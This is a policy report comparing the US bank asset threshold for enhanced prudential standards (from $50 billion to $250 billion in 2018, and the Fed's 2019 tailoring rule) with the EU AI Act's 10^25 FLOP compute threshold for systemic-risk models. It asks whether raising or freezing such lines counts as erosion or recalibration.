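# Thresholds for heightened oversight in bank regulation and AI law, and whether they erode

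## What a threshold for heightened oversight does, and how it can weaken

A threshold for heightened oversight is a number set in law above which firms or products face more legal duties and closer supervision than those below it. Bank law sets the threshold in dollars of assets, while AI law, which is much newer, often sets it by the amount of computation used to train a model. The two most important examples for this report are the $50 billion threshold in the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and the threshold of 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

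### Why lawmakers draw a line

The harm from a bank's failure grows with the bank's size, and not always smoothly. When a small US bank fails, the agency that insures deposits usually transfers the bank's branches and customers to a healthy bank. The failure of a very large bank can bring down the firms that lent to it or traded with it, and a government that fears this may feel compelled to rescue the bank with public money. Such a bank is called "too big to fail". Creditors who expect a rescue have less reason to watch how much risk the bank takes, so the expectation can make the bank more dangerous.

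Supervision costs effort on both sides. The United States had just over 5,000 banks at the end of 2020, and half of them held less than about $300 million. Labonte and Perkins (2021), in *Over the Line*, a study for the US Congress by its research service, give the example of a rule that forces a bank with 20 employees to hire one more accountant. The cost is heavy there and trivial at a bank with whole departments of accountants. Examiners who gave every bank equal time would likewise spend most of it on banks whose individual failure would trouble few people outside their own region. (Many small failures at once are another matter. More than a thousand mostly small institutions failed in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, at a cost to taxpayers of about $124 billion.)

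A threshold is also predictable, because a bank can tell from its own balance sheet which rules apply. The obvious alternative is designation, in which a regulator picks out particular firms, but it has a poor record in US finance. Labonte (2023) recounts in *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* that the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of US regulators, designated four financial firms that were not banks. A court threw out one designation, and the council later withdrew the other three.

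A size threshold is simple, but size only imperfectly tracks what makes a bank dangerous to others, which is its complexity and its entanglement with them. Labonte and Perkins (2017), in *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*, looked at the banks just above and below $50 billion and found no natural break, only small steps from each bank to the next. A threshold can also change behaviour. *Over the Line* reports that at the end of 2020, 160 banks were within 5% below one of the legal asset thresholds and 128 were within 5% above. This is consistent with banks limiting their growth to stay under a threshold, but some of the gap would exist without any rule because small banks outnumber large ones.

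### Banks above $50 billion

Under Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the purpose of the extra rules is "to prevent or mitigate risks to the financial stability of the United States". The rules applied automatically to every bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2017 these companies ranged from CIT Group, with $50 billion, to JPMorgan Chase, which was about fifty times as large, with $2.6 trillion.

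The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, administers these enhanced prudential standards. Several of them test whether a bank could survive a bad year. In a stress test, the Fed projects the bank's losses in an imagined recession and checks whether the bank would still have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Each bank also files a yearly capital plan. If the Fed rejects it, the bank may not pay dividends until the Fed approves a new one.

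The liquidity rules address a different danger, that depositors and lenders will want their money back faster than the bank can sell its assets. According to Labonte and Perkins (2017), every bank above the threshold had to run its own monthly liquidity stress test and keep a buffer of easily sold assets. The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) added a standard requirement to hold enough of these assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. Most banks with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets faced a less strict version.

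Other standards prepare for failure or try to contain it. A bank must write a resolution plan, or "living will", that explains how it could go through bankruptcy without using public money or causing other firms to fail. Some of these plans ran to tens of thousands of pages, and regulators found all eleven in the first wave inadequate. A limit on exposure to any single counterparty, which the Fed proposed at 25% of capital for the smaller banks in the group, would keep one failure from causing another. Each bank needs a chief risk officer, and publicly traded banks need a risk committee on the board. The risk committee requirement and a stress test that the bank runs on itself began at a lower threshold of $10 billion. If the oversight council finds that a bank poses a grave threat to financial stability, the bank's debts may not exceed 15 times its equity, and the Fed may ultimately order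 it to sell assets. The council had made no such finding by the end of 2017.

Seven years after the Act, some of the regime was not yet in force. The Fed had proposed the counterparty limit, the regular reports on credit exposure, and a set of escalating steps for banks in decline, but it had finalized none of them. The coverage that banks faced never quite matched what Congress had enacted, which complicates any later claim about how much of it disappeared.

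### AI models above 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation (with some relief for open-source models), adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of a smaller group of models, the systemic-risk tier, have additional obligations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from models with an equivalent impact.

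*Article 55*, in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online copy of the law, sets out four further duties for providers in that tier. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these rules. Finally, they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. Model evaluation has roughly the same role as stress testing in bank regulation, but none of the four duties resembles capital, which absorbs losses when the tests miss something.

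The line itself is a count of arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training takes an enormous number of them, because each piece of text passes forward through the whole model and a correction then passes back. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an approximation for large language models of the common type:

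training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 reflects about two operations per parameter on the way forward and four on the way back. Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is over the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, just under it. A provider can also calculate the total from the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, would finish the larger training run in about 35 days. Either way, the provider can estimate the total before training begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. The guidelines allow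 a 30% error in the estimate, so the true total for the larger run could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^24 to about 1.6 × 10^25, which could put it above or below the threshold.

Compute appeals to regulators for much the same reason that assets do. It combines the size of the model and the quantity of data into one figure that the firm can calculate itself. The European Commission acknowledges that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most suitable measure for now.

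The European line is softer than the bank one, because crossing it only creates a presumption. A provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but the provider bears the burden of proof and the duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can amend the number too, and under the European Commission's *Article 51* it is to do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. It makes such changes through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects.

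The European Commission has had the power to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million only since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### How a threshold weakens

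Raising the number is the most visible way to weaken a threshold, but there are at least five others.

- Lawmakers raise the number. In 2018 Congress moved the automatic line for banks from $50 billion to $250 billion.
- Regulators remove duties above it. In 2017 the Fed dropped the qualitative part of its capital-plan rules for banks under $250 billion that were not complex.
- Regulators grant exemptions or exits. Zions, a bank with about $65 billion in assets, gave up its holding company in 2018, reportedly to escape the enhanced standards, and the oversight council agreed to let it go, as Labonte notes.
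- Lawmakers delay the date. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's simplification package, postponed the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).
- Enforcement is soft. For the first year of the systemic-risk duties, from August 2025, the Commission had no power to enforce them.
- The number stands still while the risk moves below it. If better methods let a developer match the invented model above with half the compute, the new model comes in at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, just as capable and outside the presumption.

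A fixed threshold can also become stricter over time. Inflation lowers a fixed dollar threshold in real terms, so over the years it covers banks that lawmakers did not mean to include. Compute thresholds are similarly covering more models as training runs grow. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, wrote the previous summer that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. An outdated threshold can therefore be too strict for some models and too lax for others.

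### Erosion and recalibration

Whether a higher threshold weakens oversight depends on how much the economy or the technology has grown since lawmakers set it. Recalibration is a change that keeps the original coverage of risk as the economy or the technology grows. Erosion is a change, or a failure to act, that leaves a risk with less oversight than lawmakers intended when they set the threshold.

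Suppose prices double and every bank's assets double with them. Raising the threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion is then recalibration, because the same banks stay above it. Raising it to $250 billion releases banks that the original threshold covered, which is erosion unless those banks have become safer or never posed the risk at all. Some members of Congress argued in 2017 that the banks had never posed the risk. If they were right, releasing the banks removed little of the coverage that section 165 was meant to provide.

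The EU case is harder because the original coverage has two plausible readings. The Act ties the systemic-risk tier to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the European Commission does not take to mean a fixed level. On that reading, if the leading models reach 10^27 FLOP, raising the threshold to match is recalibration. But the Act also defines systemic risk by its effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights, and a model that could do serious damage in 2024 can still do it after better ones appear. Someone who cares mainly about the damage would call the same change erosion. Calling a change erosion does not settle whether it was wise. Lawmakers may be right to decide that the burden of a layer of oversight outweighs its benefits, even though the risk then gets less oversight than before.

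There are three competing views of why these thresholds change. The first is that lawmakers tighten oversight after a crisis and loosen it once the crisis is forgotten. The second is that raising a threshold mostly corrects a number that growth has made outdated. The third is that a single number is the wrong test, so arguing over its level is misguided. The evidence for and against these views comes from five disputes: whether the higher bank threshold contributed to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, whether a fixed compute threshold becomes stricter or looser over time, whether EU simplification has weakened the systemic-risk tier, whether compute thresholds in US law have been weakened, and whether heightened oversight harms competitiveness, as those who want to loosen it often argue.

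## How the US bank threshold rose from $50 billion to $250 billion

### Where the $50 billion figure came from

Congress set the $50 billion threshold in 2010 with little explanation. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in March 2015, Richard Shelby, the committee's Republican chairman, called the number arbitrary and complained that no legislator or regulator had ever properly explained it (hearing transcript, *Examining the Regulatory Regime for Regional Banks*, 2016).

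A Senate report from April 2010, quoted by Kini (2015) in testimony to the House, described graduated rules that started at $50 billion so as to avoid identifying any bank as systemically significant. The likely worry was that creditors would infer from a short list of dangerous banks which ones the government expected to rescue. A low threshold made this harder to infer because it also covered many ordinary banks.

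If that was the aim, Congress knowingly covered banks whose failure would not cause a national crisis. Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, took this view at the 2015 hearing, saying that the rules were never only for banks that were too big to fail. He pointed to the damage in Cleveland when National City, a large regional bank, did not survive the 2008 crisis. So even if a $60 billion bank could fail without causing a crisis, Congress did not necessarily include it by mistake.

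By 2017 the threshold covered 27 US bank holding companies and the US arms of 12 foreign banks, according to Labonte and Perkins. They counted the firms that were in the Fed's stress tests or due to enter them. Tarullo (2015), then a Fed governor, told the committee that the Fed had sorted firms above the threshold into three groups. Banks with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets faced only a basic set of enhanced standards. Banks with at least $250 billion, or with $10 billion in foreign assets, also faced stricter capital rules and the full liquidity coverage ratio. Eight banks on an international list of global systemically important banks faced further requirements. So $250 billion was already a major dividing line in US bank regulation before Congress moved the statutory threshold there.

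### Who wanted a higher threshold

Regional banks complained that they were paying for rules meant for a different kind of firm. Deron Smithy, the treasurer of Regions Bank, told the 2015 hearing that the threshold imposed costs on banks regardless of their business model or complexity. Regions, a $120 billion bank in Alabama, took deposits and lent them to households and businesses. Another witness, the lawyer Oliver Ireland, cited a study by the Treasury's Office of Financial Research in which systemic risk varied by a factor of more than 100 among banks above $50 billion. Shelby added that compliance costs might even give the Wall Street banks an advantage over much smaller regional banks.

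Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, submitted a written statement for the same hearing asking for a threshold of $250 billion. His bank lent to technology companies and expected to reach $50 billion soon. Without the change, he wrote, the bank would have to divert significant resources from lending to compliance, with no meaningful reduction in risk, given the "low risk profile of our activities and business model" (quoted in The Lever, an investigative news outlet). Fortune (2023) reports his supporting argument that a bank in the traditional business of taking deposits and lending to growing companies posed no systemic risk. This argument treats a simple business as a safe one, but a bank that only takes deposits and makes loans can still fail quickly in a run.

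Becker got the $250 billion threshold he asked for, and his bank spent more than half a million dollars on federal lobbying before the law changed, according to The Lever. In May 2015, SVB's announcement *Sixty-Two Mid-Size and Regional Banks Write in Support of Shelby Systemic Risk* (2015) publicized a joint letter supporting Shelby's bill to raise the threshold. *Shelby's SIFI change unlikely to be 'game-changer' for big banks* (Soukup and Burkard, 2015) reported that the committee advanced the bill the same week, but it did not become law. Almost 400 financial institutions lobbied for the Act that eventually passed, according to Vallardes (2023). The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Raising the Bank "SIFI Threshold" Would Make the Financial System Safer* explains that a task force at a Washington think tank had recommended $250 billion in 2014, before Becker proposed it.

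Some of the people who wrote and enforced the original rules also thought $50 billion was too low, though they had smaller increases in mind. Barney Frank, the former congressman and one of the Dodd-Frank Act's two namesakes, called the figure a mistake in 2016, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Dodd-Frank Author* (2016). In an interview on Red River Radio (2016), Frank said he had reached this view by 2013 and wanted a line "well above $100 billion". Della Rosa, in *Arkansas bankers, namesake of Dodd-Frank agree it should've been more lenient*, gives his preferred figure as $125 billion or more. By 2016 Frank had an interest in the matter, as a director of Signature Bank, which had less than $50 billion in assets. The interviewer in Commercial Observer's *Barney Frank Wanted to Focus on Affordable Housing* (2016) raised the bank's size when asking why he wanted a higher threshold.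 By his account, however, Frank had changed his mind two years before he joined the bank's board in 2015.

Tarullo (2014), in *Rethinking the Aims of Prudential Regulation*, suggested a threshold of perhaps $100 billion. He thought living wills and the Fed's elaborate stress tests unnecessary for banks between $50 billion and $100 billion. In his 2015 testimony, he explained that a bank with $60 billion or $70 billion in assets had to assemble its data to fit the Fed's models and run the Fed's scenarios through its own models, at considerable expense. The Fed gained only modest benefits, which it could probably get in other ways. He supported a higher threshold only if regulators kept the power to demand more capital or liquidity from particular banks, and he thought it "very ill-advised" to take that power away.

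Neither Frank nor Tarullo argued for an automatic threshold of $250 billion. Tarullo's plan would have kept Fed-run stress tests and a basic set of the other standards for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, a range that included Silicon Valley Bank when it failed.

### The opposition and the Budget Office's estimate

Many opponents agreed that regulators should treat a regional bank more lightly than JPMorgan Chase, but said the Fed already did. The economist Simon Johnson told the Senate Banking Committee in 2015 that the Dodd-Frank Act contained no one-size-fits-all requirement and that regulators had followed its instructions to vary the rules. Brown asked the banks to name the standards that did not suit them and say whether the Fed could fix the problem without a new law.

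The bill that succeeded was S. 2155, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, was its chief sponsor, and ten Democrats co-sponsored it. Its sponsors presented it as relief for regional banks such as SunTrust and Fifth Third, according to the Washington Examiner's *Budget office*. The Lever recounts that Democrats on Congress's Joint Economic Committee warned that Silicon Valley Bank and others of its size would escape nearly all the enhanced rules. Silicon Valley Bank had only just passed $50 billion at the time.

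Opponents' best evidence came from the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office. Its estimate of 5 March 2018, *S. 2155 Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act*, concluded that the bill would make the failure of a bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets more likely, because enhanced standards would cover fewer assets. The office gave no figure for the increase, but described the yearly probability of a large failure or a financial crisis as small under existing law and "slightly greater" under the bill.

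It also estimated that the bill would add $671 million to federal deficits over ten years. Very little of that sum came from bank failures due to the higher threshold. The threshold change accounted for $460 million, but $432 million of this was mostly supervision fees that the Fed would no longer collect. The extra cost of resolving failed banks was only $28 million. (The Budget Office had assessed the committee's version of December 2017, which ended the fees for all banks below $250 billion. The final Act ended them only below $100 billion, so the real loss of fees was probably smaller.)

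The $28 million is an average over many possible decades, most of them without a large failure. As a hypothetical example, an extra 0.28% chance of a failure that costs $10 billion would produce the same average. So the estimate was compatible with a very expensive failure.

The Senate Banking Committee's *Brown Statement On CBO Score Of S.2155, The Dodd-Frank Roll Back Bill* made the finding sound more dramatic by describing the danger as the failure of "a Wall Street or global megabank". The Budget Office's warning about the threshold concerned regional banks, though a separate part of the bill, on a leverage rule, affected a few very large ones. The Office of Senator Sanders' *CBO* quoted the warning accurately, and Bernie Sanders, who also opposed the bill, argued that Congress should not move any closer to another bailout.

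### What the 2018 Act did

The Senate passed the bill by 67 votes to 31 on 14 March 2018, with 17 votes in favour from the Democratic caucus. The House passed it by 258 to 159 on 22 May, and President Trump signed it two days later. The key provision, section 401, treated banks differently according to their size, as Woodall, Eitel and colleagues (2018) explain in *"Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act" is Enacted*.

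- Below $100 billion, banks left the section 165 regime immediately. Publicly traded banks with at least $50 billion still needed a risk committee.
- Between $100 billion and $250 billion, the standards would lapse after 18 months, in November 2019, unless the Fed decided to apply them. The Fed could also release a bank earlier.
- At $250 billion and above, the standards still applied automatically, as they did to any global systemically important bank whatever its size. Even here Congress eased some terms. For example, it cut the number of required stress-test scenarios from three to two.

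The middle group matters most for what came later. To apply a standard to one or more of these banks, the Fed had to issue an order or a rule, with public notice and comment. It also had to find that the standard was appropriate either to protect financial stability or to promote the bank's safety and soundness. That test was not demanding, because the Fed did not need to show that a bank's failure would threaten anyone else. Regardless of whether it applied other standards, the Fed still had to run "periodic" stress tests of these banks.

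Before 2018 the Fed had to apply enhanced standards to a $200 billion bank and could only adjust how strict they were. Under the Act, most of those standards lapsed for such a bank unless the Fed acted to apply them. The Act also required the Fed to tailor the standards to differences in risk, complexity and size among the banks they covered, which had previously been optional.

The Roosevelt Institute's *How 2018 Regulatory Rollbacks Set the Stage for the Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) repeats a count by the institute's analyst Mike Konczal that the Act removed protections for 25 of the top 38 banks. Labonte and Perkins' list of 38 banks from mid-2017 supports this count, since 25 of them had less than $250 billion in assets and were not global systemically important banks. "Removed protections" is accurate for the five banks with less than $100 billion, which held about 2% of the assets on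 the list. Congress left the treatment of the other 20, which held about 19%, to the Fed, so the outcome for them depended on what the Fed did next. Nine of those 20 were US arms of foreign banks, for which the Fed had separate rules.

### The 2019 tailoring rule

The Fed proposed its rule in October 2018 and completed it in 2019. The rule sorted large banks into four categories by five indicators: size, cross-border activity, reliance on short-term wholesale funding (money borrowed from financial firms and markets instead of ordinary depositors), assets outside the bank itself, and off-balance-sheet exposures (Atlanta Fed 2019). A bank with at least $100 billion in assets could move into a stricter category based on any of the other four indicators. Labonte gives the triggers and shows where each bank stood in September 2018, just before the proposal.

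- Category I contained the eight global systemically important US banks. They kept the strictest version of every standard.
- Category II was for other banks with $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity. No bank met the size test, but Northern Trust, with well under $250 billion, qualified through its foreign business. Banks here kept most of the strictest capital and liquidity rules.
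- Category III was for banks with $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in any of the three remaining indicators. It included U.S. Bancorp, PNC and Capital One. These banks kept yearly Fed-run stress tests, but they could now ignore unrealized losses on many of their securities when they calculated their capital. Those with little short-term wholesale funding also had a lighter LCR.
- Category IV was for the remaining banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. There were eleven, including SunTrust, Fifth Third and Regions. They lost several standards and had weaker versions of others.

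While the rule loosened some requirements, it also brought some large companies that own savings institutions, such as Charles Schwab, under the enhanced standards. These companies had avoided most of those standards because they were not bank holding companies. The rule relied less on size alone than the $50 billion threshold had.

Category IV drew the most criticism. According to The Lever, Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial rules, told the Fed that weakening the standards for these banks could be disastrous. It pointed out that even the smallest of them was twice the size at which the original Act had applied automatically. The Fed defended the rule by saying that it reduced compliance work for firms with less risk and kept the strictest requirements for the largest and most complex ones.

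The table shows how the rules changed for a hypothetical bank with $200 billion in assets, little foreign business and little short-term wholesale funding. The main source for the earlier rules is Labonte and Perkins. The Roosevelt Institute has the most detailed list of the later rules, but it campaigned to reverse the changes, so its judgements about their effects need more caution than the list.

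| Requirement | Before the 2018 Act | After the 2019 rule | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-run stress test | Every year | Every two years | Congress required "periodic" tests; the Fed chose the interval |
| Stress test run by the bank | Twice a year | None | Congress ended the duty; the Fed could have kept a periodic test |
| Capital plan | Every year | Every year | The Fed; the Act did not change this rule |
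| LCR | Less strict version | None | The Fed and other bank regulators |
| Bank's own liquidity stress test | Monthly | Less often and in less detail | The Fed |
| Living will for the holding company | Required | None | Congress ended the duty; regulators did not restore it |
| Limit on exposure to one counterparty | Proposed, not in force | None | The Fed |
| Risk committee (publicly traded banks) | Required | Required | Congress |
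| Unrealized losses on securities | Bank could leave most out of its capital | No change | Regulators, in earlier capital rules |
| Emergency limits on a bank that poses a "grave threat" | Available | Not available | Congress |

Under the old rules, having more than $10 billion in foreign exposure was alone enough to put a bank of the same size in the stricter group. Banks in that group had to meet the full LCR and could not leave unrealized losses out of their capital. The 2019 rule replaced this trigger with a threshold of $75 billion in cross-border activity.

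### What Congress required and what the Federal Reserve chose

Congress alone was responsible for releasing banks below $100 billion, since the change required no action by the Fed. Congress and the Fed share responsibility for the looser rules on banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Congress ended the automatic duties for these banks, but it did not order the Fed to drop the LCR or to run stress tests only every second year. Yearly tests would also have met the law's requirement for "periodic" tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) likewise says the Fed "chose" to exempt Category IV banks from some requirements and to apply weaker versions of others.

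Some important rules were outside the Act. The Fed had issued its capital-plan rule under other powers, and Derek Bush (2018), in *Regulatory Relief Act*, noted that the rule's threshold would stay at $50 billion unless the Fed changed it. Woodall and colleagues expected regulators to align such rules with the new thresholds anyway. They also noted that Congress had expressly preserved the regulators' power to act against any bank to keep it safe.

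The Fed's discretion was limited, though. Congress had ordered it to tailor its standards, and a rule that restored every old standard for every bank above $100 billion would have been hard to reconcile with that order. There was also political pressure. The Roosevelt Institute argues that the bill's 67 votes in the Senate signaled to regulators and bank examiners that they should go easier on mid-sized banks, even though its text contained no such instruction. That pressure plausibly explains the rule's general direction, but not each choice in it. For example, the Fed kept yearly capital plans for Category IV banks but dropped yearly stress tests, although the Act would have allowed it to keep both.

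The Fed can also use its discretion to tighten requirements or add new ones under existing law, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in March 2023. The strength of oversight for a bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets therefore depends largely on who runs the Fed.

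## The view that oversight is loosened once a crisis is forgotten

Congress passed the 2018 law ten years after the crisis that had led it to set the $50 billion threshold. On one view, that interval did more to get the law passed than anything regional banks said about their costs. This view holds that voters support strict financial rules while they remember a crash, but regulated firms never stop trying to loosen them.

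### Coffee's regulatory sine curve

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this pattern the "regulatory sine curve". His paper *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) builds on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will usually organize better than a large group whose members each have a little. A bank can estimate the cost of a new rule and hire people to fight it. Millions of people would suffer if the bank collapsed, but hardly any of them gain enough from the rule to spend a year defending it.

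A crisis interrupts this imbalance because the public is angry, and an ambitious politician can gain by organizing it and passing a law. Public attention then moves elsewhere, but the agencies still have years of detailed rules to write, and the industry is by far the best-informed party commenting on them. Coffee expects the law to be implemented equivocally, then enforced weakly, and finally cut back. He calls the prevention of systemic risk "a political orphan" because even the banks' usual opponents may not defend it. Limiting systemic risk can also mean less lending and fewer jobs, so pension funds and unions, which often speak for investors, may even take the industry's side.

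A threshold is especially vulnerable to this kind of pressure. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, writes that the exact size at which a bank comes under stricter rules provokes no emotional response from the public. Nobody could have campaigned to repeal the regulation of mutual funds after Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, but banks could easily lobby to redefine which of them were systemically important, and promise jobs and credit in return. Coffee calls the threshold "a first target" for lobbyists. His example of a firm in the size range released from the stricter rules is Countrywide, the largest US subprime mortgage lender, which had between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets and was close to insolvency when Bank of America bought it. He argues that stress tests might have exposed its weakness earlier.

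Coffee's most detailed example is about pay. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act told regulators to restrain bonuses that could lead a financial firm into serious losses. In 2011 they proposed making large banks defer part of their executives' bonuses, but left each bank's board to decide which traders and other staff the rule would also cover. Even this version never became final. Regulators circulated another in 2016, and the Trump administration shelved the project, though Congress had not repealed Section 956.

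The pay rule is strong evidence for the theory's claim about lobbying but weak evidence for its claim about forgetting. The first proposal stalled under the president who had signed the Act, when US unemployment was still close to 9%. Few people can have forgotten the crisis by then, but the public probably never heard about the rule.

Post-crisis laws also fade at different speeds. Coffee writes that the US banking and securities laws of the 1930s stood largely untouched for about half a century, while the Dodd-Frank Act stayed that way for only a few years. He suggests that the 1929 crash produced more vivid villains, whose conduct better matched the reforms.

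### Dagher's ten crises

In *Regulatory Cycles* (2018), Jihad Dagher, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, looked for the same pattern in ten booms and busts across three centuries. Nine came from a well-known list of the greatest financial bubbles: the South Sea Bubble of 1720, the US crash of 1929, the Japanese, Swedish and South Korean crises of the 1990s, the dot-com crash, and the crises of the late 2000s in the United States, Ireland and Spain. Dagher added the English crisis of 1825. For each, Dagher used existing histories to judge whether laws, enforcement and supervision became looser in the boom and stricter in the bust. Dagher takes no position on how strict the rules should have been.

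In almost every case, deregulation came shortly before or during the boom, and governments often encouraged the lending too. In Spain, regional governments controlled the savings banks that financed much of the construction. After the crash, governments passed new laws and often created new agencies, usually under new leaders, since voters nearly always removed the party in power. Sweden fits this pattern least well because, although it lifted old restrictions on its banks, supervision did not weaken during the boom. Dagher attributes this to strong institutions and low corruption.

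England in 1825 is an especially clear example of loosening. The Bubble Act of 1720 had barred people from forming companies with tradable shares unless Parliament approved. Parliament repealed it in June 1825, at the height of a boom in which many of its members had invested. Panic followed in the last quarter of the year, and by the end of 1826 close to 10% of English banks had failed.

The earliest examples fit this view less neatly. Coffee describes the Bubble Act as the work of a Parliament enraged by the South Sea crash. Dagher dates it to June 1720, when share prices were still high, and explains that the South Sea Company wanted the Act because it would stop rivals from competing for investors' money. Anger at the crash therefore cannot explain why Parliament passed the Act, though it may explain why Parliament kept it for a century. The first major reform after the 1825 crisis is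 also hard to classify, because it removed a restriction. It allowed banks outside London to have many shareholders, so that they could raise enough capital to survive a run.

Dagher admits that quantitative evidence is scarce. Staffing at US financial regulators declined from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s and rose again after 2008, which fits the theory. But in Ireland, spending on supervisory staff kept rising during a boom, even though the government openly promised light regulation. World Bank surveys of many countries suggest that regulation tightened more after crises that cost governments more.

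Dagher chose the ten booms because they ended in crashes, so the study cannot show how often governments loosen rules without a disaster following, or what share of post-crisis rules survive. Dagher's only conclusion about survival is that these rules do not always outlast the next boom.

Dagher also doubts that lobbying is the main cause. Bankers always want influence, so lobbying cannot easily explain why policy changes direction. One alternative is that during a long boom, voters and honest politicians come to believe that finance is safe and see less need for strict rules. US survey data give this some support, since confidence in banks peaked near the height of both the dot-com and housing booms. Another possibility, closer to Coffee's account, is that voters learn about regulation only after a crisis, and regulated firms gain influence as voters lose interest. In a later paper also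 called *Regulatory Cycles*, Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022) add a model in which electoral incentives amplify the swings in regulation, because competent politicians take risks with regulation to show voters that they are competent.

### The designation of non-bank firms

The insurer AIG was at the centre of the 2008 crisis but was not a bank, so the Dodd-Frank Act let the Financial Stability Oversight Council place non-bank financial firms under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. All four had lost the designation by the end of 2018, and the council has designated no other non-bank firms since.

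The four firms lost their designations for different reasons, and not all of them fit the cycle theory well. GE Capital sold much of its business, and the council released it in 2016, while Barack Obama was still president. The firm had become less dangerous to escape the extra rules, as designation was supposed to encourage. MetLife sued, and a federal judge threw out its designation, also in 2016. The Trump administration later abandoned the appeal. The releases of AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018 fit the theory better, although AIG had also shrunk considerably since the crisis.

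The council then made new designations harder. Its 2019 guidance on using the power favoured an "activities-based approach", in which the council first asks other regulators to deal with a risky practice wherever it occurs, and designates a particular firm only if that fails. The council also promised to weigh costs against benefits and to assess how likely the firm was to get into serious trouble. FSOC (2023) replaced this guidance with a version that dropped both promises.

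In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose restoring the activities-based approach and the two tests, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). Debevoise, another law firm, writes in *Back to the Future* (2026) that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". Sullivan & Cromwell note that the council would also, for the first time, consider impediments to economic growth when it identifies risks to financial stability. In July the council was still working on the final text, according to FSOC (2026). The Treasury's summary of the September meeting, reprinted in Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes only on a budget and on minutes.

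The industry's case for the change seems reasonable. The Investment Adviser Association's *IAA and Trades Support Proposed Interpretive Guidance* argues that designation should be a last resort and that the 2023 guidance let the council pursue firms that may not threaten the wider economy. Designation also burdens one firm but not its rivals, whereas a rule on an activity treats competitors alike. But the test of how likely a firm is to fail is weaker in a boom, when almost every large firm looks healthy.

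The council's guidance on designation has changed direction with each change of party in the White House. Memories of the 2008 crisis faded further between 2019 and 2023, yet the council made designation easier in 2023. It proposed that change a month after Silicon Valley Bank failed, so renewed alarm about bank failures may have contributed. Still, party control accounts for all three changes, compared with at most two for fading memory.

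### What followed the failures of 2023

Three US banks with more than $100 billion in assets failed between March and May 2023: Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic. That July, bank regulators proposed stricter capital rules for every bank above $100 billion. Much of the plan implemented a 2017 international agreement known as the Basel III endgame, but applying the stricter rules to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets was a more direct response to the failures.

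Banks campaigned hard against the plan. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had sought to raise capital requirements for the biggest banks by 19%, but later cut the increase to 9%, according to Banking Dive. Barr outlined the softer version in September 2024, though regulators never formally proposed it. Most of the new rules would no longer have applied to banks with less than $250 billion in assets. The main official behind the tougher rules had thus accepted the old $250 billion threshold for most of them within 18 months of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, and under the same president.

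The next full attempt, in March 2026, went in the opposite direction. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes proposals covering banks of all sizes. The Fed's board approved them six to one. Barr dissented; he had by then lost the supervision post to Michelle Bowman but remained a governor.

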